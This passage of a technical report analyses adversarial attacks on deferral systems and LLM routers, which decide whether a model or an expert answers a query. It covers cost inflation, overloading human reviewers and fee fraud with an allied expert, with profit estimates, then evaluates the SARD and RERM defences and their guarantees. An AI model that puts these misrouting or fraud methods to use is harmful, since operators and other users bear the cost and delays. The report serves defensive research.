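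An operator might respond to the rising bill by raising the router's threshold until half the prompts go to each model again. This would bring the bill back to normal, but the attacker's prompts have the highest scores and would still reach the expensive model, leaving less room there for other customers' prompts. If 20 of every 100 prompts are the attacker's, only 30 of the expensive model's 50 places remain for the other 80 prompts, and the share of other customers' prompts that reach it falls from 50% to 37.5%.

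A customer on a flat fee gains by diverting prompts to the expensive model, because the operator pays for the better answers. Promptfoo, which publishes a database of attacks on AI applications, lists this motive as "model arbitrage". A customer who pays for each call to the expensive model gains nothing by diverting prompts to it, and could usually just select it. If a flat-fee customer sends 1,000 prompts a month, half of which would normally go to the cheap model, diverting 80% of that half would cost the operator $3.60. If 100,000 customers did the same, which they could do by copying the same few words, it would cost $360,000 a month.

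### Attacks that make networks work harder

The closest experiments on added cost are attacks that make a neural network use more time or energy. They are an analogy, since most target a single network and involve no choice between agents that an attacker could manipulate. The first used sponge examples, inputs designed to maximise the time or energy needed to process them. According to the summary in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), energy use and delay rose about 30-fold in language models whose parameters the attacker could read, and a single input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

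The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) explains that translation systems produce their output piece by piece, so longer outputs take more time. Longer outputs could also make misrouting more expensive. If an attacker doubles the length of an answer and diverts the prompt to a model that costs ten times as much per token, the answer costs twenty times as much.

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, attacked a system much closer to deferral. They used networks with several exits, where an input leaves at the first exit that is confident enough. They put the part of such a network up to the first exit on a small device and the rest in the cloud. The device answers if the first exit is confident enough and otherwise sends the input to the cloud, much as a main model defers to an expert.

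The DeepSloth attack uses PGD to push the prediction at every exit towards equal probabilities for all classes, which is the least confident prediction possible. Ordinary attacks mostly made the network confidently wrong, so the inputs still exited early.

| Data set | Sent to the cloud, before and after | Average delay, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% → 96% | 0.5 ms → about 11 ms |
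| Tiny ImageNet | 67% → 99.97% | 7.4 ms → about 11 ms |

Altering an image took about 2 milliseconds on a graphics card and added 10.5 milliseconds of delay on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on Tiny ImageNet. Hong and colleagues concede that altering an image takes more computation than classifying it, which could make the attack unattractive if the victim loses only computation. Here the victim also lost network time. The imbalance would be far greater with a human expert, because 2 milliseconds of computing could use up five minutes of the expert's time.

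A variant of DeepSloth made almost every input go through the whole network while keeping accuracy at 81%, not far below the usual 88%. Accuracy checks might therefore miss it, just as they might miss the attacks on routers.

*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) describes a later attack that plants the same weakness during training, so that the network takes more energy and time to run on every input. The attacker needs to control only a few model updates, which could happen when, for example, the operator outsources training.

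*AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) attacks pipelines in which one model's output determines which models run next. In its traffic-monitoring example, a detector sends people to one model and cars to a licence-plate reader that needs about 32 times as much computation per item. Attacking the car branch multiplied total computation by 1,254, compared with 41 for the person branch. The changes to the input were the same size in both cases, so the difference came from the choice of path.

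In the worst case, the attack multiplied computation by 2,407. The figures for the five basic pipelines come from models with untrained weights, so they are a weak guide to deployed systems. They also depend on the altered image making the detector report dozens of objects that are not there, each of which creates work for the later models. A rejector does not multiply work this way because it sends each query to one agent, so no query can cost more than it would with the most expensive agent.

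Li and colleagues also built a more realistic version of the traffic pipeline that limited how much work could pile up between models. Without these limits, the attack cut the pipeline's speed from 0.578 to 0.006 images per second. The version with limits kept its speed by discarding 96.7% of the detections.

### Overloading a human expert

Computing capacity is easy to expand, but a hospital can't hire another radiologist within the hour. Suppose a system receives 100 queries an hour and normally defers 9 of them to one specialist, who needs five minutes for each on average and can therefore handle 12 an hour. If queries arrive at random and review times vary as the simplest queueing model assumes, the average time from referral to answer, in hours, is

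$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda - D}$$

where $\mu$ is the specialist's capacity, $\lambda$ is the normal number of referrals per hour and $D$ is the number that the attacker adds.

| Diverted queries per hour | All referrals per hour | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 20 minutes |
| 1 | 10 | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 11 | 1 hour |
| 2.5 | 11.5 | 2 hours |
| 3 or more | 12 or more | Keeps growing during the attack |

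Diverting 2% of queries to the specialist triples the average wait, and diverting 3% takes up all the specialist's spare capacity. Legitimate queries are delayed too, because the specialist has to open a case to find out that it did not need a human. If an attacker diverts 6 queries an hour for eight hours, about 24 cases will still be waiting when the attack ends, and the specialist will need another eight hours to clear them while normal referrals keep arriving. The effect on the bill is much smaller. At $20 per consultation, 3 extra referrals an hour add $60 to the usual $180.

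The model is crude. Queries that the system would normally answer itself may be easy, and a specialist might handle each one in one minute instead of five. It would then take about 15 diverted queries an hour to use up the spare capacity.

The usual deferral loss includes a fixed consultation cost however long the expert's queue is, so a rejector trained on it will keep sending queries to an expert who is hours behind. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, instead model a queue of posts awaiting human review. They were concerned with ordinary surges in traffic, but their figures suggest how little spare review capacity there can be. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, or one for every 4 million posts. Sending one extra post in a thousand to review would give each reviewer about 200 more posts per working day.

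At Facebook's size, however, one post in a thousand is 60 million posts a month, which only an intermediary or a very large network of fake accounts could supply. In the example, 3 queries an hour overwhelm the specialist, and one user could send that many. That user could submit new queries altered so that the rejector defers, without tampering with anyone else's.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied a similar attack on systems that call for a fallback whenever they cannot certify the model's answer as robust. If the model always runs first and the fallback runs on a share $a$ of the inputs, the average cost is

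$$c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$$

The paper estimates that a human takes about 1,000 times as long as a model to classify something. In one test on handwritten digits, the model failed to certify 3.7% of ordinary images and 83% of images with a small white square in the corner. If every failure goes to a human, the square raises the average time per image from 38 to 831 times the model's own.

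In a hypothetical example, Lorenz and colleagues describe how such an attack could exhaust the reviewers at an app store and delay new apps and updates. Unlike an attack on a rejector, it requires the attacker to have tampered with the model or its training data so that the white square has this effect.

Some schemes that pay people for reports have already been overloaded. curl, an open-source program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026. *TechRadar's report on the decision* quotes the project's explanation that the payments had led to "overload and abuse". In October 2026 Google stopped accepting some reports to its open-source scheme because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers, as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google had warned of the problem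 in March, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

These cases are analogies, since nobody had to fool a rejector to reach the reviewers. The senders mostly wanted the reward, and the overload was a side effect. Still, the cases show that worthless submissions can shut out valid ones, and that limits on individual users are hard to enforce. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that curl's lead developer tried banning people who sent AI-written reports, but a banned user could open a new account the next day.

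### Fraud by an expert's partner

Montreuil and colleagues describe a third motive in their two-stage study. One of the system's experts, perhaps a specialist doctor or an outside AI service, earns a fee per query. Under a private arrangement with that expert, the attacker uses the targeted attack to send it more queries and takes a share of the extra income.

Let $f$ be the expert's fee and $m$ what it costs the expert to answer one query. If the attack raises the expert's share of the altered queries from $s_0$ to $s_1$, and altering a query costs $k$, the partners' average profit per altered query is

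$$(s_1 - s_0)(f - m) - k$$

They break even when $k = (s_1 - s_0)(f - m)$.

The prices here are based on the three-agent example from the start of the report, in which expert 1 was right and charged 0.1, expert 2 was wrong and charged 0.3, and an error costs 1. If 0.1 stands for $20, expert 2's fee is $60 and an error costs the operator $200. Suppose that expert 2 spends $20 answering each query, and that the attack raises its share of queries from the normal 10% to 89%, the share estimated earlier for the weakest expert on CIFAR-100. Expert 2 then receives 79 extra queries for every 100 altered, which earn it $3,160 after its own costs. The scheme is profitable if altering a query costs less than $31.60.

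At an assumed $2 an hour for a graphics card, the 2 milliseconds of computing that DeepSloth needs per image cost about a ten-thousandth of a cent. The larger expenses are access to the inputs, knowledge of the rejector and the risk of getting caught. If it costs $10,000 to build a good substitute for the rejector, the partners recover the money after about 320 altered queries. If they could lose a contract worth $100,000, and each altered query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing them, their expected loss is $10 per query, which still leaves a profit.

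Suppose instead that the expert is a language model that earns 1 cent per query and spends 0.4 cents answering it. With the same diversion rate, the partners gain less than half a cent per altered query. They would need to alter about 2.1 million queries to recover $10,000, and even a tiny risk of exposure would outweigh the gain. The fraud therefore seems more tempting with expensive human experts, although they also have the least capacity for extra work. Unlike a saboteur, an attacker who wants fees has to stop before the expert's queue fills up.

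On a query like the one in the example, the operator loses $240, while the partners profit by $40. The operator pays $60 to expert 2 instead of $20 to expert 1, and it bears the $200 cost of an error that expert 1 would have avoided. Nobody has measured such losses, and the two-stage experiments had no consultation costs.

To carry out the attack, the allied expert needs a partner who handles the inputs before they reach the rejector, because the expert sees a query only after the rejector has assigned it. An ordinary user controls too few queries to make much money this way, and usually doesn't want a worse answer. A better partner would be a clinic that uploads scans for thousands of patients, or a company whose software prepares the images or forwards the prompts.

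Some intermediaries tamper with what passes through them. *Help Net Security's report on the LLM routing layer* describes a study of 428 services that relay requests to language models. One of the 28 paid services and 8 of the 400 free ones inserted malicious code into the commands that models sent back. They did not alter users' prompts or try to change which model answered, but a service in that position could just as easily add a few words to every prompt.

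### Medical billing as an analogy

Health care offers the best evidence that people will manipulate inputs for money. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, March 2019) points out that American doctors and hospitals write the records that determine what insurers pay them. Many submit codes for more expensive services than they performed, which is known as upcoding, and some exaggerate the length of anaesthesia. The article puts total medical fraud at $250 billion. Finlayson told Axios (*A blind spot for medical AI*, 2019) that the problem arises because the person who sends in the data may have different incentives from the owner of the system that analyses it.

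The article also describes how simple fraud might develop into adversarial attacks. If an insurer paid for removing a mole only when a classifier judged a photograph of it suspicious, a dishonest clinic might first send photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer then checked whose mole it was, the clinic could send the right photograph with an invisible alteration. As of 2019, Finlayson and colleagues had found no such attacks in health care. Insurers have since had more reason to automate their checks. *The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, cites studies in which fraudulent claims fell by up to 20–30% after the introduction of AI-based analysis.

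Upcoding differs from misrouting in that it changes what the payer believes happened, not who does the work. Self-referral and kickbacks are closer to the allied-expert scenario. In a self-referral scheme, a provider sends patients to its own business or one it has financial ties with. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020* lists self-referral and kickbacks among the known types of provider fraud. It cites only one study of self-referral but 14 of billing for services that nobody provided. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study and may not show which fraud is more common, but billing for a service that nobody provided is clearly simpler than diverting a patient.

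In a deferral system, an expert who can bill for queries that never arrived has no need to attack the rejector. Misrouting becomes worthwhile when the operator checks each bill against its own records, because a diverted query leaves a genuine record that the rejector chose that expert and the expert answered.

Wrongdoing may also be hard to prove. Finlayson and colleagues note that rotating a photograph can be enough to fool a classifier, and a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle. Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, quotes a definition of upcoding that does not depend on intent. Under this definition, upcoding occurs when a patient's code is higher than it would have been if payment did not depend on it. An operator could apply the same test to a clinic by comparing the scans the clinic sends to a system that pays its partner per query with those the clinic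 sends elsewhere.

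## Can a rejector be trained to resist the attacks?

Training can make a rejector largely resistant to the attacks that researchers have tried. Training the rejector with a penalty for unstable scores raised the CIFAR-100 system's accuracy under the untargeted attack from 17.2% to 49.8%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 72.8% to 67.0% and took hundreds of times as much computation. Stronger attacks than those tested have existed since 2020, so the defended systems are probably less secure than the results suggest.

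### How SARD works

Montreuil and colleagues' two-stage defence, SARD (smooth adversarial regularized deferral), changes only how the rejector learns. Once trained, the rejector still picks the highest-scoring agent and takes no longer to do it.

An attacker misroutes a query by changing the differences between the agents' scores, so SARD penalises a rejector whose score differences can change a lot within the perturbation budget. For agent $j$, let $\bar\Delta_r(x,j)$ be the list of its leads over the other agents, $r(x,j)-r(x,i)$ for every $i\neq j$. SARD replaces the smooth penalty for not choosing agent $j$ with

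$$\tilde\Phi(r,x,j) = \Phi^u_{01}\big(r/\rho,\,x,\,j\big) + \nu \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le\gamma} \big\lVert\bar\Delta_r(x',j)-\bar\Delta_r(x,j)\big\rVert_2$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty, with all the scores divided by a margin setting $\rho$. The second is the largest possible shift in agent $j$'s leads, multiplied by a penalty setting $\nu$. For each batch of training inputs, the procedure is as follows:

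1. Collect every agent's answers to the original inputs and compute the costs and complementary costs.
2. For each agent, run PGD to find the input within the budget that shifts that agent's leads the furthest. The search starts from an input that is already slightly altered, because the shift at the original input is zero and gives no direction to follow.
3. Multiply the shift by $\nu$ and add it to the agent's ordinary penalty.
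4. Multiply each agent's total by its complementary cost, add up the results, and add a small charge for large network weights.
5. Adjust the rejector's parameters to reduce the sum.

In the earlier worked example with the linear rejector, expert 1 leads at the input (0.5, 0.5), and each feature can change by up to 0.16. For all three agents, the search finds the largest shift at (0.34, 0.66), the input that sent the query to expert 2.

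| Agent | Change in its leads | Size of shift | Complementary cost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | +0.10 over expert 1, −0.22 over expert 2 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| Expert 1 | −0.10 over main model, −0.32 over expert 2 | 0.33 | 2.3 | 0.77 |
| Expert 2 | +0.22 over main model, +0.32 over expert 1 | 0.39 | 1.1 | 0.43 |

The products add up to 1.54. With $\nu$ at 0.01, the value in the CIFAR-100 experiment, the penalty adds only 0.015 to an ordinary surrogate loss of 5.11. A real network's scores can shift much more than these do, so a small $\nu$ may still have a noticeable effect.

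The opposite change, to (0.66, 0.34), produces shifts of the same size, even though it only increases expert 1's lead. SARD therefore discourages steep changes in the scores whether or not they would help an attacker.

This helps explain why the defence reduces accuracy. Suppose training halved the differences between the agents' weights and added constants to the scores so that expert 1 still led expert 2 by 0.3 at (0.5, 0.5). An attacker would then need a budget of 0.30, up from 0.15, to make their scores equal. But the constants are the same for every input, so the rejector would also respond less to real differences between inputs, which are its only basis for choosing an agent.

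### How strong is the penalty?

Apart from side effects on the optimisation, only the product $\nu\rho$ of the two settings matters. With a larger $\rho$, the rejector needs proportionally larger scores for the same ordinary loss, and larger scores also shift further.

The penalty comes from *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, which introduced it for ordinary classifiers and set both $\nu$ and $\rho$ to 1 by default. In the deferral experiments their product is much smaller, from 0.00175 on DermaMNIST to 0.05 on California Housing. The proof that the penalised loss is an upper bound on the loss under attack requires the product to be at least the square root of the number of alternatives to each action, which is 1.7 for four agents and 3.5 for the 13 actions of the CIFAR-10 system. The penalties in the seven experiments were 35 to 1,700 times weaker than the proof requires, so it does not cover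 the results, which come from tuning.

### What changes in one-stage systems?

For one-stage systems, Montreuil and colleagues propose RERM-C for classification and RERM-R for regression (RERM stands for regularized empirical risk minimization). RERM-C applies the same penalty to the single list of labels and experts, and runs a separate PGD search for each entry.

It also changes the ordinary part of the loss. RERM-C gives every action its own term, weighted by the sum of the costs of all the other actions, whereas the undefended surrogate has no separate terms for wrong labels. For a CIFAR-10 image that expert 1 gets right and the other two experts get wrong, each of the nine wrong labels has a cost of 1, the true label has a cost of 0, and the experts have costs of 0.05, 1.075 and 1.1. The true label's weight is therefore 11.225, and each wrong label's is 10.225.

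These weights are so similar that the ideal lead of the true label over a wrong one is only $\log(11.225/10.225)$, or about 0.09. The undefended loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the lead grows. Small errors in the network's estimated scores can erase a lead of 0.09, which may be one reason RERM-C loses accuracy on unaltered images.

RERM-R also has to protect the system's own prediction. It replaces the predictor's error in the loss with the worst error an attacker could cause within the budget, and trains the predictor and rejector together on that loss. A linear predictor's worst error grows with the size of its weights, so putting less weight on features an attacker could change can reduce the loss.

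### The results

The table gives each result without the defence and then with it. For the first three systems, which are two-stage, the last column shows the most damaging target.

| Data set | Measure | No attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, % | 72.8 → 67.0 | 17.2 → 49.8 | 13.4 → 62.1 |
| Pascal VOC | Precision | 44.4 → 43.9 | 9.7 → 39.0 | 17.4 → 39.5 |
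| California Housing | Error | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.29 → 0.17 | 0.41 → 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, % | 82.67 → 75.60 | 27.47 → 52.00 | 19.80 → 68.67 |
| DermaMNIST | Accuracy, % | 83.39 → 81.80 | 30.82 → 71.12 | 27.08 → 80.65 |
| Communities and Crime | Error | 9.96 → 12.09 | 18.08 → 12.13 | 56.74 → 19.67 |
| COIL 2000 | Error | 7.02 → 7.39 | 11.61 → 7.41 | 8.31 → 7.40 |

The defence improved every result under attack. Without an attack, performance did not visibly worsen on California Housing and worsened slightly on Pascal VOC and COIL 2000. On Communities and Crime, the error without an attack rose by 21%, which the one-stage paper describes as comparable performance. The paper also reports that the defence reduced the error under the targeted attack by nearly 37%, but the fall from 56.74 to 19.67 is 37 points, or 65%.

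The defence lowers accuracy on unaltered queries, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many queries an attacker alters. If the untargeted attack alters a share $a$ of the CIFAR-100 images, the system's accuracy is $72.8-55.6a$ without the defence and $67.0-17.2a$ with it. The defence therefore improves overall accuracy only if the attacker alters more than 15% of the images. This threshold is 22% for CIFAR-10 and 4% for DermaMNIST. An operator who expects a few altered queries a day would lose accuracy by adopting the defence on the CIFAR systems, although it might still be worthwhile if the altered queries were the ones with the most at stake.

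The operator could also stop deferring. On unaltered CIFAR-100 images, the main model alone gets 61.0% right. Deferral adds 11.8 points without SARD and 6.0 with it, so the defence gives up about half the benefit of having experts. Under the untargeted attack, the defended system gets 49.8% right, well below the main model's 61.0%. This comparison favours the main model, though, because its score is for unaltered images and an attacker could also attack it directly.

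On Pascal VOC, the defended system scores between 39.0 and 39.7 under every attack, whichever agent the attacker targets, which is close to the 39.5 that the main model scores alone. Perhaps the defended rejector sends most altered pictures to the main model. If so, the attacks remove the benefit of deferral but do no further harm.

### Can an attacker still steer queries?

SARD appears to make steering harder but not to stop it. On CIFAR-100, targeting expert 3 lowers accuracy only from 67.0% to 64.8% with SARD. Expert 3 is right 5.8% of the time, so by the capture calculation from the two-stage experiments, this drop is consistent with the attack capturing about 4% of the images, compared with 89% without SARD.

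The results differ for the other experts. Targeting expert 1 lowers accuracy to 62.4%, which corresponds to a capture rate of about 35%, and targeting expert 2 lowers it to 62.1%, which corresponds to about 22%. These capture rates are more likely to be underestimates than overestimates, because the easiest images to divert are probably those on which the target is nearly as good as the usual agent, and diverting them barely affects accuracy.

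SARD therefore does much more to stop a saboteur who wants wrong answers than to stop someone working with a competent expert to collect fees. If expert 1 can still gain a third of the altered queries, the fraud described earlier is still profitable, though at a lower rate. Montreuil and colleagues report only accuracy, and the system has no consultation costs, so their results do not show how much money the fraud would still bring in.

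### What does the training cost?

Most of the extra computation comes from running a separate search for each agent. Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass through the rejector, the same as an ordinary training step. Per epoch (one pass through the training data), SARD multiplies the cost by

$$1 + \text{agents} \times \text{PGD steps}$$

For CIFAR-100, with four agents and 40 steps, the factor is 161. The defended rejector also trained for 1,500 epochs, three times as many as the undefended one.

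| System | Agents | PGD steps | Factor per epoch | Epochs, undefended → defended | Total factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 40 | 161 | 500 → 1,500 | 483 |
| California Housing | 4 | 10 | 41 | 100 → 400 | 164 |
| Pascal VOC | 3 | 20 | 61 | 70 → 70 | 61 |

Montreuil and colleagues consider the overhead modest on current hardware but give no training times. This is plausible for their small networks. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so the undefended rejector needs 25 million forward and backward passes and the defended one needs about 12 billion. If a graphics card handles 100,000 passes a second, training takes about four minutes without the defence and a day and a half with it.

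A factor of 483 would be much harder to accept for a large rejector, such as the 8-billion-parameter router in the language-model experiments. It would also apply again whenever a change of agents required retraining.

The factor is larger for one-stage classifiers because it grows with the number of labels as well as the number of experts. Montreuil and colleagues do not state how many PGD steps they used. With 40 steps, the factor would be 521 for the CIFAR-10 system, which has 13 actions, and 4,121 for a system with 100 labels and three experts.

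A single search per input might be enough. In the linear example, the same altered input produced the largest shift for all three agents, so two of the three searches were redundant. One search would reduce the CIFAR-100 factor from 161 to 41, but neither paper tests whether it would protect a real rejector as well as separate searches do.

### How good are the tests?

PGD is the only attack in either paper, and a defence can do well against it just because its search misses the harmful inputs. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed how common this is by retesting more than 50 defended classifiers from 35 papers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 classifiers. A version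 of AutoAttack that used slightly more computation left only one exception.

One reason is PGD's fixed step size. Croce and Hein found that step size strongly affects the result, and that extra steps often help little because the search stalls. Their improved version starts with a step of twice the budget, halves it when progress slows, and resumes from the best input found so far. If the CIFAR-100 tests used the same 40 small steps as SARD's training, they attacked the defended rejector with the kind of small-step search it had been trained against.

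The attacker's objective matters even more. When a classifier is extremely confident, the slope of the cross-entropy loss can be so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, simply dividing all the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective, though it changed none of the classifier's decisions. Croce and Hein therefore use an objective that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

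$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the right class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Across 43 classifiers, a conventional PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced average accuracy to 54.84%. The improved search reduced it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the new objective.

The untargeted attack on a rejector has a related weakness. Training pushes the rejector towards the point where the surrogate's slope is zero, which leaves PGD little gradient to follow. A better attack would target each wrong agent in turn, as suggested earlier for undefended systems, with larger steps and several starting points. With at least three agents, the objective above would also work if the right agent replaced the right class.

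AutoAttack also includes a black-box attack that uses no gradients, so it can expose a defence that merely makes the gradients uninformative. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences, because defences have often failed against adaptive attacks tailored to them. Against SARD, an adaptive attacker might target queries where two agents' scores are already close, or make changes that the training did not cover. Neither paper reports a test with a larger budget or a different norm than in training.

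The original penalty gives ordinary classifiers real protection, which is some reason for optimism about rejectors. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* tested classifiers trained with it against AutoAttack and a stronger form of PGD. The largest network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 33.76% under PGD and 31.05% under AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-10 it was 59.35% and 57.77%. But those classifiers had $\nu$ set to 1 and trained on altered images from a search with random starting points, so the result doesn't guarantee the same protection for rejectors with penalties a hundred times weaker.

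The CIFAR-10 deferral result also looks surprisingly good. RERM-C's very small network, with a penalty 500 times weaker than the original, kept 52.00% accuracy under the untargeted attack. That is close to the 53% to 56% that several earlier defences for ordinary classifiers reached under AutoAttack with networks of 34 to 40 layers. Some of the deferral system's robustness may be real, since choosing the right specialist can be easier than naming the right class, but a weak attack would produce the same result.

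The experts may also account for part of it. The earlier fee calculation puts the average fee for attacked DermaMNIST images at 0.028 with the defence. If that calculation is right, the defended system deferred on at least 22% of those images, and the undefended one on at most 8%. The DermaMNIST experts are simulated, so altered images cannot mislead them as they might mislead a real neural network.

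### What did the defence compete against?

Neither paper compares its method with standard adversarial training, in which a network learns directly from attacked inputs. A simple version for a rejector would run the untargeted attack once per training input and minimise the ordinary surrogate on the result. With 40 attack steps, each epoch on CIFAR-100 would take about a quarter as much computation as SARD's. Montreuil and colleagues say that adapting such methods to one-stage deferral is beyond the scope of their work. In the two-stage paper, they argue that a single altered input does not capture the worst case for every agent, but they do not test whether searching separately for each agent produces a more robust rejector.

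*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* did make this kind of comparison, against TRADES, an established method that penalises differences between a classifier's outputs on original and altered inputs. Under AutoAttack, the new penalty beat TRADES by 0.6 to 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. If the advantage were equally small for rejectors, most of the improvement in the deferral experiments would come from adversarial training in general, and an operator could get it from a method that needs less computation.

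It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. On CIFAR-100, the defended rejector trained for longer than the undefended one, used regularization to keep its parameters small, and used complementary costs where Mao and colleagues' method uses different weights. These changes could make the scores less steep even without the penalty. The papers don't report a run with $\nu$ set to zero and everything else unchanged, which would separate the effect of these changes from the penalty's, or runs with several values of $\nu$, which would show how much clean accuracy is lost for each gain in robustness.

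Both defences come from the same research group. It appears that no one has independently replicated either one or tested a rival training method on the same deferral systems. Both also rely on small numerical changes to the input, so to apply them to a language-model router, an operator would first need another way to search for harmful changes to a prompt.

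## What do the mathematical guarantees for robust training prove?

The guarantees prove that, under certain assumptions, a rejector that perfectly minimises one surrogate loss also minimises a cautious version of the worst-case deferral loss. SARD, the defence that Montreuil and colleagues tested, minimises a different surrogate, with a penalty much smaller than the proofs require. The theorems therefore don't cover the rejectors in the experiments, and they don't guarantee anything about individual queries.

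### Three versions of the worst case

Call the set of altered inputs within the perturbation budget the ball around the original input. An attacker sends one input from this ball, so the worst case is, as before, the highest cost among the reachable agents:

$$\ell_{\text{single}} = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le\gamma} c_{r(x')}$$

The theorems are about larger quantities, which allow a separate altered input $x'_j$ for each agent $j$. In their one-stage paper, Montreuil and colleagues add up the costs of all the reachable agents:

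$$\ell_{\text{one}} = \sum_{j} c_j \max_{x'_j}\mathbf{1}[r(x'_j)=j]$$

The two-stage version starts from the complementary costs:

$$\ell_{\text{two}} = \sum_{j=0}^{J} \tau_j \max_{x'_j}\mathbf{1}[r(x'_j)\neq j] + (1-J)\sum_{j=0}^{J} c_j$$

Here agent $j$'s term counts if the attacker can get the query sent to a different agent. If the rejector chooses the same agent throughout the ball, every term counts except that agent's, and the total is that agent's cost. If the choice changes anywhere in the ball, every term counts and the total is the sum of all the agents' costs, including agents the attacker can't get the query sent to.

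In the three-agent example with a budget of 0.16, the attacker can reach expert 1 (cost 0.1) and expert 2 (cost 1.3) but not the main model (cost 1.0).

| Loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Single altered input | Larger of 0.1 and 1.3 | 1.3 |
| One-stage | 0.1 + 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Two-stage | 1.0 + 0.1 + 1.3 | 2.4 |

Only the first value is a loss that an attacker could cause. The single-input version captures the worst case exactly for an attacker who sends one input, although Montreuil and colleagues reject it in the two-stage paper because it "does not fully capture the worst-case scenario". The other two losses are upper bounds, as the one-stage paper states for its own loss.

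Separate inputs are still useful because they split the problem into one adversarial classification loss per agent, which existing theory can handle. Minimising an upper bound is also safe, because if the two-stage loss on a query is 0.1, no attack within the budget can cause a loss above 0.1.

However, this caution can mislead when the loss stays high. Suppose the main model is wrong and has a cost of 1.0, while two experts are right and have a cost of 0.1 each. If an attacker can only switch the query between the two experts, the switch does no harm and the true worst-case cost is 0.1, but the two-stage loss is 1.2. A rejector that always used the main model would have a two-stage loss of 1.0, so this loss favors it even though its answer is always wrong. The one-stage loss ranks the two rejectors correctly, at 0.2 and 1.0, but it can also become very large. If an attacker can reach all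 nine wrong labels for a CIFAR-10 image, the one-stage loss is at least 9, though no single altered input could have a cost above 1.1.

### What the theorems state

Directly minimising these losses is computationally intractable for most kinds of rejector, so the theorems concern a surrogate. It uses a ramp function of an agent's lead $v$ over a rival:

$$\Psi_\rho(v)=\min\{1,\ \max\{0,\ 1-v/\rho\}\}$$

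The ramp is 1 when the agent is level or behind, falls in a straight line as it pulls ahead, and reaches 0 at a lead of $\rho$. The penalty for agent $j$ combines its ramps against all its rivals, at the worst input in the ball:

$$\tilde\Phi_j = \max_{x'_j}\ \Psi^u\Big(\sum_{i\neq j}\Psi_\rho\big(r(x'_j,j)-r(x'_j,i)\big)\Big)$$

With cross-entropy, $\Psi^u(v)$ is $\log(1+v)$. The full surrogate, $\tilde\Phi$, multiplies each agent's penalty by its complementary cost and sums the results. Some definitions in both deferral papers subtract the scores in the opposite order, which would penalise an agent for scoring higher. The two-stage consistency proof uses the order given here.

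Write $\mathcal{E}(r)$ for a rejector's average loss over the data and $\mathcal{E}^*$ for the lowest average that any rejector in the chosen family can reach. The main two-stage theorem is then

$$\mathcal{E}_{\ell}(r)-\mathcal{E}^*_{\ell}+\mathcal{U}_{\ell}\ \le\ \Psi^u(1)\,\big(\mathcal{E}_{\tilde\Phi}(r)-\mathcal{E}^*_{\tilde\Phi}+\mathcal{U}_{\tilde\Phi}\big)+\Delta_0$$

where $\ell$ is the two-stage loss, $\Delta_0$ is the main model's shortfall against the best model of its own kind, and the two $\mathcal{U}$ terms are minimizability gaps, explained below. If the gaps are zero, the main model is within $\varepsilon_0$ of its best and the rejector is within $\varepsilon_1$ of the surrogate's minimum, then the two-stage loss is within $\varepsilon_0+\Psi^u(1)\,\varepsilon_1$ of its own minimum. This is a consistency result: as the surrogate approaches its minimum, so does the loss that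 matters. The one-stage theorem for classification has the same form without $\Delta_0$. For regression, where the predictor and rejector learn together, the factor is the larger of 1 and $\Psi^u(1)$.

The theorems assume that the family of rejectors is symmetric, meaning that exchanging the agents' scores always gives another member of the family. An ordinary neural network with one output per agent satisfies this assumption. A router that chooses between a weak and a strong language model by comparing one score with a fixed threshold does not, because the threshold acts as the weak model's score and can't be exchanged with the strong model's.

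The guarantees also assume local margin consistency. For every input, the family must contain some rejector whose scores stay at least $\rho$ apart, and in the same order, throughout the ball. This is easy to satisfy, because a rejector that ignores its input and always gives the agents scores of 0, $\rho$ and $2\rho$ meets the condition everywhere. The assumption doesn't require any one rejector to be both stable and right on every input.

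That harder requirement is hidden in the minimizability gap:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\ell}=\mathcal{E}^*_{\ell}-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\inf_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(r)\mid x\big]\Big]$$

The first term is the lowest average loss that a single rejector can achieve. The second is the lowest average loss possible if the operator could pick a different rejector for each input. The gap is the extra average loss from having to use the same rejector for every input.

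### The constant is upside down

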